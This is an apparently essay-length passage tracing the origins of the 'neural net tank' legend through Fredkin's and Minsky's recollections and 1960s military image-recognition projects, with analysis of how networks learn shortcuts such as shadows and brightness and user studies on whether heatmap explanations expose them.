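Such conflicts prove that most of the details are wrong, but something may still have happened, because a true story would also pick up false details over decades of retelling. Branwen makes a better argument, which is that the citations for the tank story lead back to Dreyfus and stop there. Branwen compares it with another popular tale, in which the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop expected one graduate student to solve computer vision in a summer. That tale is also badly distorted, but it can be traced to a real document, a 1955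 proposal saying that ten people could make a significant advance on some problems in artificial intelligence in two months.

### What Fredkin and Minsky remembered

The best lead came from Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist who had founded an image-processing company in the early 1960s. On 26 February 2013 he emailed Yudkowsky to say that the story "comes from me". Fredkin wrote that about half a century earlier he had been at a meeting in Los Angeles where someone gave a paper on training a "random net" to detect tanks in a picture. After the talk he stood up and said it was obvious that the picture with tanks was taken on a sunny day and the picture of the same field without them on a cloudy day. He suggested that the net had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one.

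In his email, Fredkin does not say that anyone tested this. Branwen infers that nobody ever confirmed it, because Fredkin was well connected in a small field and would probably have heard of a confirmation and mentioned it. That is reasonable, but it is a lot to conclude from a few sentences. Fredkin also does not name a speaker, laboratory or conference, and he was recalling a remark from fifty years earlier.

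Still, one detail slightly supports Fredkin's memory. He puts the tanks in the sun, as the earliest printed versions do, although the man he was writing to had published a version with the tanks under cloud. But Fredkin could have got that detail from Dreyfus.

If Fredkin remembered correctly, he saw the difference in lighting himself, but he could not tell from the audience whether the network used it, so there is no witness to the failure. Even the bias in the pictures is uncertain, because he describes only two, and the speaker may have picked those as illustrations from a larger and more varied set.

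Minsky told his version of the tank story on camera in January 2011, in Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research*, right after another story about a perceptron. A friend in Italy had trained one to distinguish scores of Bach's chorales from scores of chorales by students at the local conservatory. Looking through the pages, Minsky noticed that one set had single whole notes in a bottom corner, where the other usually had four quarter notes. His friend then checked the data and confirmed that the perceptron had been using this difference.

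Minsky's account is first-hand. He says whose machine it was, though he doesn't give a name, how he spotted the shortcut, and who checked it. He was recalling events from decades earlier and isn't sure which corner it was, but he is specific about the details that matter. His account is also good evidence that an early perceptron could learn a shortcut.

He then says that a "similar thing" happened at "one of our research institutions". After a little training, a perceptron learned to separate forest scenes with camouflaged tanks from scenes without them, and it was right every time. A few hours later, its embarrassed makers discovered that they had developed the two rolls of film differently, which left one set of pictures a little darker. The perceptron was measuring total light. Minsky gives no name, place or year and does not say how he knew. Branwen finds him as vague about the tanks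 as everyone else. That seems right, although Minsky was much better placed than most tellers to have heard about such an incident from the people involved.

The two recollections could be of the same event. If a laboratory had overdeveloped one roll of film, someone in the audience might well have mistaken the brighter picture for one taken on a sunny day. Fredkin's remark could also have reached Minsky as gossip, with the detail about the film added in the retelling. Neither man's account helps us choose between these explanations.

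### Branwen's reconstruction

Branwen argues that Fredkin's remark turned into the tank story, and that the remark was about a network from Philco, an electronics company. Philco did have a tank project. Laveen Kanal, who worked on it, described it in the foreword to a 1991 book on neural networks and pattern recognition. In 1962 and 1963 his group built a layered network of threshold units and used it on aerial photographs of tanks. By his account, it worked well enough that the Army agency funding the previously unclassified project classified the final reports. Kanal and his colleague N. C. Randall did publish a paper on their method in 1964.

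Branwen's reconstruction has seven steps, which rest on very different amounts of evidence.

| Step | What Branwen proposes | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Kanal and Randall's work is the subject of a talk around 1960–63, with Fredkin in the audience | Kanal documents the project and Fredkin remembers a talk about tanks; nothing shows that it was about Philco's network |
| Question | Fredkin asks if the network has learned brightness | Fredkin's email, fifty years later, which recalls a comment rather than a question |
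| No answer | Nobody can settle the point on the spot | Conjecture |
| Anecdote | Listeners repeat the remark until a possible flaw becomes an actual one, and the Philco group never rebuts it | Kanal documents that the Army classified the results and that the group lost its promised funding; the rest is conjecture |
| Spread | The story circulates because nobody contradicts it | Two late recollections, of 1984 and 1990 |
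| Mutation | Tellers invent what is missing, such as how the researchers found out | Plain to see in the versions since 1992; conjecture before that |
| Fixation | Dreyfus prints the story and it spreads around the world | The 1992 texts, which later authors quote |

The account of how a remark became an anecdote is plausible. It explains why the versions agree fairly well that the network picked up on light but differ greatly on how anyone found out, as one would expect if the original contained a suspicion about light and no discovery. However, since 1998 writers have probably copied a good deal from Fraser, rather than always returning to Dreyfus's text as Branwen thinks. The 200 photographs, the Pentagon and the cloudy tanks all appear in Fraser but not in Dreyfus.

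The link between Fredkin's meeting and Philco is the weakest part. Both involve tanks, a trainable or at least adjustable network, and the early 1960s. Branwen also notes that Fredkin's company was in Los Angeles and did military work, which makes it likely that he went to such meetings but doesn't establish who was speaking. However, Fredkin remembered a "random net" that someone had trained, while Kanal's group designed its network in a deliberate hierarchy and, as he stresses, calculated the weights with statistical methods instead of training it step by step. Fredkin may have used "random net" loosely or confused two talks, but his description fits a perceptron better than it fits Philco's machine.

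Branwen writes in the introduction that the seed of the story "could not have run into the issue" because the Philco group prepared its data carefully. Later, Branwen says more cautiously that it is unclear whether Philco's method could have relied on overall brightness. Either way, the argument defends only Philco's work, and if Fredkin was listening to somebody else, Philco's precautions have no bearing on the network he criticised.

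### Other machines that looked for tanks

Branwen doubts that a different Army project was the real origin. Other projects should have left reports and spin-offs behind, and tanks do not seem to have been a major subject of early neural network research. Searches mostly turned up papers about tanks used as containers, such as those for mixing chemicals.

More recent archival work weakens this argument. *Undercover Algorithm* (O'Connor, 2022) uses declassified CIA documents to show that the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which studied spy-plane and satellite pictures, spent 1963 to 1966 trying to turn the perceptron into a tool for its analysts. O'Connor writes that nobody had previously published any record of American intelligence evaluating the machine. A contract document from January 1966 lists other "promising" systems for recognising targets, including the Army's Tactical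 Target Recognizer, a Natural Image Computer for an Army mapping agency, an Air Force device, and Minos II, which Stanford had built for Fort Monmouth. The document describes all of them as having serious deficiencies but does not mention weather.

One candidate appears in the CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963), which covers two briefings that March, just about half a century before Fredkin's email. One was on the perceptron. The other was on CONFLEX I, a "conditioned reflex" computer that had grown out of an Air Force study contract, with a prototype finished in November 1962. Its developers were applying it to aerial photographs. (A paper attached to the report does list "tanks" among the objects a machine might find, but apparently means storage tanks.)

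Army tanks certainly appear three years later, in the CIA's *Final Technical Report Analysis of Prenormalization Techniques for Imagery Screening* (1966). It describes a learning program that imitated CONFLEX I, whose disc memory had failed. The program's targets included tanks, aircraft and bridges, and some experiments had it distinguish tanks from background terrain. The contractor wanted to know whether the program would still recognize an image that had been turned or shifted, so most tests reused the training pictures. Some target pictures also contained opaque edges and "auxiliary information".

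A program could easily have found a shortcut in such pictures, and testing it on the same pictures would not have exposed the shortcut, though this doesn't show that the program found one. But this was a trainable tank recogniser, separate from Philco's, with military pictures and American government money behind it. The CIA released the report in 2005, ten years before Kaufman's search. Other researchers in the field worked near Los Angeles, including Hawkins and Munsey, who were at a division of Ford in Newport Beach. *Automatic Photo Reading* (Hawkins and Munsey, 1963) presents their method as an alternative to electronic "brain" analogues, so the method is a poor match for Fredkin's random net.

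None of this newer material documents the tank failure. O'Connor does not mention it, and neither does the abstract of Irwin's *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects* (2024), a study that traces the CIA's perceptron tests back to wartime research on human perception. The newer material does add more places where the failure could have happened.

### How much the silence shows

Kaufman gave three reasons for thinking someone had made the story up. Even the earliest tellers called it a legend or possibly apocryphal, although he thought it could have happened only five to ten years before. The story lets its audience feel cleverer than the experts. And although many people would have worked on such a project, nobody had come forward to correct it.

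He withdrew part of the first reason in October 2017, after a commenter pointed him to Kanal and Randall's paper, which showed him how early such work had begun. If the failure happened around 1962, people telling the story in 1992 were doing so thirty years later, long enough for a real event to turn into hearsay. The flattery explains why people would pass on a false story, but they would enjoy a true one just as much. As for nobody coming forward, Fredkin came close to doing so in 2013, though he traced the story to a comment he had made rather than to a failed Army project.

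What remains is an argument from silence: if this had happened, there would be a trace of it. How strong that is depends on how likely a trace would be. In terms of odds,

odds after finding no trace = odds before × P(no trace | it happened) / P(no trace | it did not happen).

If the failure never happened, the probability of finding no genuine record of it is close to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that we start with even odds that the failure happened. If a real failure would have left a findable trace 90% of the time, finding none lowers the odds to 0.1 to 1, or a probability of about 9%. If it would have left one only 30% of the time, the odds fall to 0.7 to 1, and the probability is still about 41%.

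The higher figure is closer for the story as people usually tell it. A finished system that went to the Pentagon and came back would have involved contracts, test reports and dozens of people, some of whom would later have had good reason to tell the story themselves. This is even more true of a failed demonstration to NATO officers, or of armed tanks firing at everything on an overcast day.

Minsky's version, if it happened, might have left no written record. Researchers who discover within hours that they have mixed up their film processing fix the mistake and carry on without writing a report. Whether it involved tanks or anything else, such a mistake would survive only in conversation, as this story did. If a network relies on the lighting and nobody ever notices, the failure leaves no trace at all.

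Secrecy weakens the argument further, but by less than one might think. The Army classified Philco's final reports, where a late failure would appear, but the group could still publish some of its work. Kanal and Randall published in 1964, they and T. J. Harley later published a defence of their general approach, and in 1991 Kanal wrote about the tank project and its classified results. He had an interest in remembering the project as a success, and the Army could have classified the results because they were embarrassing. But there is no evidence of that, and Kanal says they were classified because the project succeeded. The CIA files are a better reason for caution. They had been open for years before O'Connor wrote about them, so the fact that nobody has found a record of a failure may only mean that few people have looked in the right files.

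Branwen's phrase "definitely not real as usually told" is therefore justified, because the usual telling combines details that first appear in different decades and describes the sort of public failure that would have left records. "Probably never happened" is also fair if it refers to an Army tank detector that passed its tests, went to the customer and failed because of the weather. It goes too far if it means that no early network ever separated tank pictures by their brightness. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim than that. Some catalogues are less careful. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, lists "Image Classification of Battle Tanks" as an incident, even though one of the reports filed under it is *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*.

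The most useful document to find would be the programme of the Los Angeles meeting, if one survives. It would show who gave the talk Fredkin remembered, and researchers could then search the speaker's reports for any mention of a brightness problem.

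## Could a network have learned the weather instead of the tanks?

The best-documented tank recogniser of the 1960s could have sorted its photographs by their shadows, but almost certainly not by their overall brightness. Kanal and Randall built it at Philco and described it in 1964. Liu (2024) describes its design in *A Scrapbook of Neural Network Lores*. A Laplacian filter, which responds to edges, reduced each grey aerial photograph to a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each either 1 or 0. Twenty-four threshold units each took a weighted sum of cells and output 1 if the sum was high enough. A final unit did the same with those 24 results and classified the photograph as "tank" or "no tank".

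Liu writes that the final unit learned its weights by the perceptron rule, which adjusts them after each mistake, but Kanal recalled setting all the weights by statistical methods. The difference matters little here because both procedures favour any pattern of cells that separates the labelled pictures, whether it comes from tanks or from the light.

Little is known about the results, and Kanal gives no accuracy. Branwen notes that the number of pictures matches the legend's, and judges from the photographs that the aircraft flew too low for clouds to appear and that the lighting was similar throughout, possibly on purpose. If so, the network had no difference in weather to learn. But a few printed examples can't establish that for the whole set, so it still matters what the filter would have done with such a difference.

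### What an edge filter removes

The simplest Laplacian compares each point in a picture with its four neighbours. If *c* is the brightness of the point and *n*, *s*, *e* and *w* are the brightnesses of the points above, below, right and left of it, then

*L* = 4*c* − (*n* + *s* + *e* + *w*).

The cell becomes 1 if *L* is above some threshold *T*, and 0 otherwise. Now make the whole picture brighter by adding *k* to every point:

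4(*c* + *k*) − (*n* + *s* + *e* + *w* + 4*k*) = *L*.

The *k*s cancel, so the cells do not change. This holds for any filter whose weights add up to zero, so it doesn't matter if Philco used a more elaborate one. Slow shading disappears too. If brightness rises steadily from left to right, *e* is as far above *c* as *w* is below it, and the two differences cancel. A 1962 report by the Philco group, which Branwen found, says that the Laplacian "eliminates absolute brightness scale".

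Changing the contrast, however, can change which cells become 1. Multiplying every point by *k* also multiplies *L* by *k*, so a cell becomes 1 if *L* is above *T*/*k*. Contrast would have no effect only if the threshold were zero, because *kL* is positive whenever *L* is. But with a zero threshold, film grain would randomly set cells on flat ground to 1 or 0, so the designers had good reason to set it higher. The table uses a threshold of 30.

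| Part of the picture | *c* | *n* | *s* | *e* | *w* | *L* | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat ground, 40 brighter | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint edge | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 0 |
| Faint edge, 40 brighter | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Faint edge, contrast doubled | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 80 | 40 | 1 |
| Edge of a shadow in sunshine | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 1 |

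More light on a scene multiplies the brightness of everything in it. Over the middle of film's range, the density of a developed negative rises roughly with the logarithm of the light that reached it, so multiplying the light adds a roughly constant amount to the density. If Philco's scanner measured density, the filter would therefore have removed a uniform change in light. It would not have fully removed the effect of longer development, which increases the differences in density as well as the overall level. In Minsky's version of the story, where two rolls of film were developed differently, a weakened form of the difference between the rolls could have passed through the filter.

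Trees cast sharp shadows on a clear day and almost none under thick cloud, so the same woods would produce many 1s in sun and few under cloud. A threshold unit that gives equal weight to all its cells counts the 1s, which makes "many edges" about the easiest rule such a network could learn.

The filter rules out Pereira's version of the legend, in which the pictures differ in average brightness, and answers the objection that Fredkin remembered making. It doesn't rule out the version by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in which the network learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without, or Whitby's, in which the angle of the shadows gives the answer. In the Rice lecture, the enemy tanks appear in fuzzy spy photographs. Blur makes every *L* smaller, so that difference would also pass through the filter. Branwen doubts that Philco's network could have overfitted to global brightness, and the arithmetic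 supports this, but the weather also changes other things, such as shadows.

Getting rid of the shadows as well would have had a cost. Brain, Childress and colleagues (1960), in *Graphical Data Processing Research Study and Experimental Investigation*, worked on simplifying aerial photographs for pattern-recognition machines at the Stanford Research Institute, with money from the US Army. One of their methods was purely photographic. They laid a positive transparency over a negative of the same scene and shifted one slightly sideways. Densities add, so if the positive has density *D*(*x*) at a point and the negative has *K* − *D*(*x* + δ), the sandwich has

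*K* + *D*(*x*) − *D*(*x* + δ).

Flat areas come out an even grey and only the edges remain, much as with the Laplacian. But Brain and colleagues also pointed out that a flat roof as reflective as the ground around it is visible from the air only by its shadow, which falls on two sides of the building at most. A machine that ignored shadows would miss such targets.

### What the Philco group wanted from a test

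In a 1968 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), Kanal, Randall and their colleague T. J. Harley recommended ways to build and test such machines. They expected to have few photographs of enemy targets, so they worried about fitting too many weights to too few examples. For a target area of 300 points, a simple weighted sum needs 300 weights, but a formula that also includes every pair of points needs about 45,000. Their solution was to cut the area into 27 overlapping blocks of 30 points, fit a small classifier to each block, and combine the 27 answers using a fresh set of examples.

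They also insisted on test pictures that had played no part in the design, and calculated how many a buyer would need. Suppose the machine must find 95% of the targets in plain view and raise no more than one false alarm per hundred frames. A machine that finds only 95% has a chance of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%, of finding 59 in a row, so 59 straight successes are reasonable evidence that it meets the first requirement. A machine that raises a false alarm on 1% of empty frames has a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, also about 5%, of getting through 300 without an error, so the second requirement takes 300 empty frames. With one mistake in each test, the numbers rise to 93 targets and 475 frames.

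The perfect score in the legend would not have impressed them. In their experience, results of "90, 95, or even 99.9 percent correct recognition" more often than not showed that a method did not suit the problem.

All of this protects well against overfitting, but it protects against a weather detector only if the test pictures come from varied conditions. This is because the calculation treats each picture as an independent sample of the pictures the machine will be used on. Fifty-nine tanks photographed on one sunny afternoon are 59 samples of tanks but only one sample of weather. The authors asked for "real-world imagery", which might have supplied the variety, but their calculation doesn't account for it.

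### Other machines, other targets

The Stanford project that produced the photographic sandwich was also building a small learning machine, which was 40% complete in mid-1960. It had an 8-by-8 grid of light sensors and used perceptron-type logic. Sixty-four sensors are very few for finding a tank, and Brain and colleagues wanted the machine only to show that such hardware could work.

The Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, where the perceptron began, had developed a filter that was less sensitive to brightness and contrast than the Laplacian. The CIA's *Report on Perceptron and Conflex Concerning Automated Image Recognition* (1963) includes a paper on the laboratory's photo-interpreting system, which used this filter to find objects. The system compared each point with a square frame of points around it. If the point differed from the frame's average by more than two standard deviations, and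 by at least one of the 16 grey levels, the system marked it as part of an object. Brightening the whole picture raises the point and the average equally, so the difference stays the same. Doubling the contrast doubles both the difference and the standard deviation, so the result can change only because of the one-level minimum. The system would still mark a patch of shadow as an object, and the paper lists shadows that join objects together as a difficulty.

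The system then centred each object, turned it upright, enlarged it to a standard size and passed on a black silhouette for identification. In a trial of the identification stage, it named 444 of 450 object silhouettes correctly, including 59 of 60 "tanks" (almost certainly storage tanks), and mistook 8 of 270 other shapes for objects. But the experimenters had made these silhouettes artificially, without the effects of lighting, film or weather, so the scores show only that a simple learning machine could sort clean outlines. The paper acknowledged that the hard part was getting such outlines from a photograph.

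The 1966 report in the CIA's files describes a test in which the program that imitated CONFLEX I classified real photographs, using army tanks as the target. The program learned from some pictures of tanks and backgrounds and then classified others. It got 88.9% of the tanks right, 61.4% of the backgrounds, and 84.3% overall.

The overall figure is less impressive than it looks. If *p* is the share of test pictures that showed tanks, then

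88.9*p* + 61.4(1 − *p*) = 84.3,

which makes *p* about 0.83. Five out of six test pictures were tanks. A program that answered "tank" every time would have scored 83%, only one point less than the trained one. Averaging the two separate scores gives a fairer figure of 75%, against 50% for guessing, so the program had learned something.

It is hard to say what clues other than the tanks the program might have used. Instead of working from the photograph directly, it relied on a device that swept a narrow slit across the picture, measured the light coming through, and compared the resulting wave with ten standard curves. The report describes the comparison as an adapted form of ordinary statistical correlation. Ordinary correlation doesn't change when a signal shifts up or down or grows in proportion. If the adapted form kept this property, overall brightness and contrast were useless as clues,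 but texture and surroundings could still have helped. For example, the backgrounds in the collection included snow-covered and snow-patched ground, and the report does not say whether any of the tanks stood on snow.

In another test, the experimenters turned pictures of tanks to four different angles, and the program recognised 178 of 206. The success rate hardly changed with the angle, but this doesn't show whether the program used a shortcut. Turning a photograph doesn't change its total light, its grain or the amount of shadow in it, so a weather detector would pass too. And since the test included no pictures without tanks, a program that always answered "tank" would have scored 100%.

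The contractor knew that the choice of photographs could make a machine look better than it was. In the same report, it complained that the quirks of each company's device seemed to determine which photographs the company tested it on, "since good results promote any program". It asked for a shared library of film covering different surroundings, seasons and film quality, so that every company would face the same test. The people building these machines in 1966 therefore understood much of the legend's lesson long before its first known appearance in print.

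Liu also followed a lead from Terrence Sejnowski's book *The Deep Learning Revolution* (2018). According to Sejnowski, the computer scientist Takeo Kanade said that his program for a 1974 dissertation could find a tank in one image but struggled with others that had the tank in a different position and different lighting. Liu found that the dissertation is about recognising faces and that Kanade's list of publications includes nothing about tanks. Even if this recollection is accurate, the program visibly failed on new pictures and had no early success that could have misled anyone.

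### Would brightness fool a network now?

Branwen gives several reasons why a neural network from about 2017 would be much less likely to make the mistake in the legend. These are good arguments against one particular failure, in which the network measures only average brightness.

One reason is that programmers usually standardise pictures before training, which can remove differences in brightness, depending on the method. Suppose the tank photographs have an average brightness of 90 and the empty ones 110. Subtracting each picture's own average brings both to zero and removes the difference. But software for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, commonly subtracts the same fixed numbers from every picture. If the fixed number is 100, the two groups average −10 and +10, and they are as easy to separate as before.

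Programmers also train on altered copies of each picture, some of them brighter or darker than the original. Say the two groups differ in brightness by *d*, and each copy shifts up or down by a random amount of at most *j*. Once *j* is more than half of *d*, the groups overlap, and the best possible brightness rule is right on

½ + *d*/(4*j*)

of the training copies. With a difference of 20 levels, shifts of up to 10 leave the rule perfect. Shifts of up to 20 cut it to 75%, and shifts of up to 40 to 62.5%. This gives training a strong reason to find something better, provided the shifts are large enough. It does nothing about shadows, though, because a darker copy of a sunlit wood still has all its shadows. The programmer has to think of a clue before making copies that weaken it.

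Branwen next argues that convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture, have a built-in bias towards edges and shapes. They do find edges easily, but they can compute an average just as easily. A filter that copies each pixel's brightness, followed by a step that averages the result over the whole picture, gives the exact mean brightness, and many image networks include such an averaging step just before the final decision. Many newer networks are vision transformers, which have less of this bias.

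### Many categories, then two

The argument from large collections is stronger. Branwen points out that a trick that works for one category will rarely work for hundreds of others. Suppose a clue has *m* distinguishable values, such as "cloudy" and "sunny", and there are *K* equally common categories. A rule based only on this clue gives one answer for each value, so it can name at most *m* categories and be right at most *m*/*K* of the time. With two kinds of weather, that limit is 100% for two categories and 0.2% for 1,000.

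Networks trained on many categories seem to rely on the right object often. The complete Inception v3 recognised the husky despite the snow. In a demonstration from *Picasso* that Branwen cites, covering the sky in a photograph of a tank had little effect on the output of VGG-16, another network trained on ImageNet, but covering the tank's treads had a larger one. However, VGG-16 had learned "tank" as one of 1,000 categories, so the demonstration doesn't show what it would have learned from a hundred photographs of tanks under cloudy skies and a hundred of woods in sunshine.

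A network trained on a large collection of pictures can still use different tricks for different categories. Branwen mentions a 2019 comparison by Lapuschkin and colleagues in which an older type of classifier recognised horses by a copyright watermark. A neural network given the same pictures used the horses themselves, but may have relied on the sky to recognise aeroplanes.

An army's tank detector has only two categories. A present-day team with 200 photographs would start with a network trained on ImageNet and then fine-tune it on the tanks. Branwen argues that what the network already knew about edges and shapes would be hard to remove, but the network could learn the weather without losing any of it. Training would only need to give weight to whichever existing measurements separated the two sets of photographs, and an ImageNet network can pick up shadows, haze and snow. The husky classifier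 took its inputs from the first layers of a network trained on ImageNet, and it still learned the snow. Branwen's list of real failures includes a contest in which a network pretrained on ImageNet identified fish by the boat in the picture.

### Why the easy clue tends to win

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on easy patterns. A small calculation shows one way it can arise. Let *y* be +1 for a tank and −1 for an empty wood. Suppose the program measures brightness as *ay* and tank shape as *by*, so that either measurement alone would give the right answer. Its output is the weighted sum *w*₁*ay* + *w*₂*by*. Training starts with both weights at zero and changes them in small steps to reduce the squared error.

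Each step raises *w*₁ in proportion to *a* and *w*₂ in proportion to *b*. Training ends when the output equals *y*, which happens when *aw*₁ + *bw*₂ = 1. At that point, the shares of the answer that come from each measurement are

brightness: *a*²/(*a*² + *b*²), and tank shape: *b*²/(*a*² + *b*²).

If the weather changes the numbers three times as much as a half-hidden tank does, brightness contributes 90% of the output and shape 10%. For a tank in the wrong weather, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the program answers "no tank". The program relies more on brightness only because it changes the numbers more, not because it was a better clue in the training pictures.

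Now suppose the weather matches the label in just 90% of the pictures, while the shape matches in all of them. With enough training, all the weight will move to the shape, because only the shape fits every picture. But with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, training soon reaches a point where brightness contributes about 0.77 to the answer and shape about 0.07. The program is then right on 90% of the training pictures because it follows the weather. Training then corrects the remaining errors about 29 times more slowly, so someone who stops at 90% has a weather detector.

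Deep networks are not simple weighted sums, so these figures do not apply to them. The star-and-moon network of Geirhos and colleagues did behave the same way, learning position instead of shape. But it was small and had no pretraining, so we can't infer from it how often a network would rely on the easy clue in the careful workflow that Branwen describes.

### Evidence from real collections

Branwen doubts that biased data is a common problem. The main experiment behind this doubt is a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, which used support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. Branwen reports that a car recogniser trained on ImageNet scored 57% on ImageNet's cars but 36% on those in another collection, PASCAL. Branwen is optimistic about this result because no classifier in the study fell to near zero on a new collection, and most of what the car recogniser had learned still worked.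 Branwen also lists later studies of neural networks in which the drop was small and the networks that did best on the original collection usually did best on new pictures too.

This is good evidence that ordinary training on large collections produces something useful, but weaker evidence about the tank story. In a big collection of internet photographs, cars appear in sun and rain, and so does everything else. The weather doesn't predict the label, so a network gains little by learning it. In the legend's tank photographs, the weather predicts the label every time. A small drop in accuracy between ImageNet and a similar collection shows that such perfect clues are uncommon in those collections, but not that a network would fail to learn one if it were there.

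Even a varied collection can leave traces in its pictures. Branwen expects pictures from many people, places and cameras to contain fewer systematic biases, but Liu and He's network could tell three large internet collections apart, perhaps by the faint marks that resizing leaves, as Saleknia and Sabokrou argue. If someone took all the tank pictures from one such collection and all the empty woods from another, evening out the brightness would not help, because the network could still use the resizing marks, which no one looking at the photographs would notice.

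### Would anyone notice in time?

Branwen's remaining reasons concern warning signs. The small filters in the first layers of a normal network look like lines and curves, and Branwen expects those of a pure brightness detector to look like random noise, which would alarm any researcher. That may be true of a network trained from scratch, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from pretraining. As Branwen notes, people who fine-tune a network often keep its lower layers fixed. Those filters, learned from ImageNet, would still look like lines and curves, and the weather rule would be in the final weights.

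Heatmaps are a better safeguard, provided that someone makes them and reads them correctly. A map that highlights the ground between the trees but not the tank should make people suspect that the network isn't detecting tanks. A rule based purely on brightness is harder to recognise because every part of the picture contributes a little, so the map has no obvious centre. Branwen expects such a map to look like scattered pixels, which would still be suspicious.

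The strongest safeguard on the list is to make the network mark where the tank is, which an army would want to know anyway. The weather is the same everywhere within one photograph, so it can't separate the tank's pixels from the rest, and a network that detects only cloudy skies will do no better than guess. To train a network for this task, someone has to outline the tanks by hand, and the outlines force it to learn something about their shape. Even then, the weather could influence whether it reports a tank at all. A network whose training photographs showed tanks only under cloud might outline them accurately on grey days and miss them in the sun.

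## Do explanations let people catch a shortcut?

Heatmaps protect against shortcuts only if people read them correctly, and researchers often cite the husky experiment as evidence that they do. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) counts it among the demonstrations that suggest explanations are effective for detecting shortcuts, but also cites five studies from 2018 to 2021 in which people struggled to use them this way. The paper overstates the experiment by saying that LIME exposed the snow rule in Inception-v3. The rule was in a logistic regression that used one early layer of an older Inception.

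### The husky task with comparison groups

The original result holds up well on the husky task. Colin and colleagues had six groups of about 30 people, each shown heatmaps made by a different method, in addition to the group without explanations and the group with unrelated maps. In each of three rounds, participants studied five of the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers on seven new photographs without heatmaps. Two more experiments, with about 240 people each, used the same design on other pictures. The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's answer correctly in the last round.

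| Group | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Unrelated maps | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 82.9% | 55.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |

Grad-CAM draws a coarse heatmap from a network's later layers. Occlusion hides one patch of the picture at a time and records how the output changes. SmoothGrad measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, averaged over noisy copies of the picture. People did clearly better on the husky task with any of these three methods than with no explanation, but the other three methods tested gave no clear improvement. Colin and colleagues did not test LIME, but it would probably have helped too, because it works in a similar way to Occlusion.

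The leaves came from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart, and heatmaps helped a little. The most realistic test used pictures of kit foxes and red foxes and a standard network trained on ImageNet, with no planted shortcut. Half of the predictions people saw were wrong, and none of the heatmaps helped them understand why.

Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. If the map marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the viewer doesn't know whether the network uses their length, shape or colour. They measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked in each task, and heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more similar. This is a correlation across only three tasks, but it fits the husky result, because a viewer can see that the ground marked by the map is snow in one picture and grass in the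 other.

### Predicting an ordinary network

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, also used a network without a planted shortcut. They asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether the network, which recognised 20 kinds of object, would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar ones along with the network's answers. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps of those 12 examples. The network's numerical scores were shown to half of the people who saw heatmaps and half of those who didn't.

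People with heatmaps predicted correctly 60.7% of the time, against 55.1% for those without, a barely significant difference (p = 0.045). The scores made no significant difference. Even 60.7% is low. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so answering "yes" every time would have been right 71% of the time, though participants couldn't have known that. Across all groups, participants did worst on the network's mistakes, predicting 46.9% of its false reports and 36.7% of its misses. This is discouraging because finding a shortcut usually depends on understanding mistakes.

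The heatmaps also changed what people paid attention to. When asked which features the network used, people with heatmaps named things a heatmap can highlight, such as ears and legs, in 83.9% of their answers, compared with 54.6% for people without heatmaps. The group without heatmaps more often mentioned the background or the colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that heatmaps may lead people to neglect properties of the whole picture, such as brightness and contrast, because a heatmap can't mark them.

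Similar pictures can help people predict a classifier's answers where heatmaps do not. In *Won't you see my neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would call a photograph baseball-related. In the last round, people who also saw the four photographs the classifier measured as most similar got 14.3 out of 20 right, against 12.8 for the rest. Someone who assumed the classifier was always right would have scored 14. The extra pictures also made people worse at judging for themselves what was baseball. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% before they saw the similar pictures to 93.4% in the last round.

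### Would people reject a faulty classifier?

Predicting a classifier's answers is only a proxy for deciding whether to use it, which is the decision that matters. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people, most with some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. The participants saw photographs, the classifier's breed predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether the classifier was ready for sale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

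To build the faulty classifier, the researchers gave each of ten breeds its own background, such as a canyon for every beagle and snow for every Great Pyrenees. Participants saw photographs in which each breed had the same background as before, so the predicted breeds were presumably nearly all correct and did not expose the problem. In the husky study, by contrast, people saw two revealing mistakes.

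With two of the three kinds of heatmap, people rated the faulty classifier lower than a sound one, so the abstract's conclusion that people "fail to identify defective models using attributions" (heatmaps) is too harsh for those two. With SmoothGrad, the average rating was 3.77 for the sound classifier and 1.98 for the faulty one. With a simpler method, which marks the pixels that the output is most sensitive to, the averages were 3.88 and 2.35. With the third method, Integrated Gradients, people rated the faulty classifier slightly higher (3.05) than the sound one (2.81). Some participants still recommended the faulty classifier with every method, although most said the heatmap had not marked what they expected. The study also had no group without heatmaps, so the odd backgrounds alone may have lowered some of the ratings.

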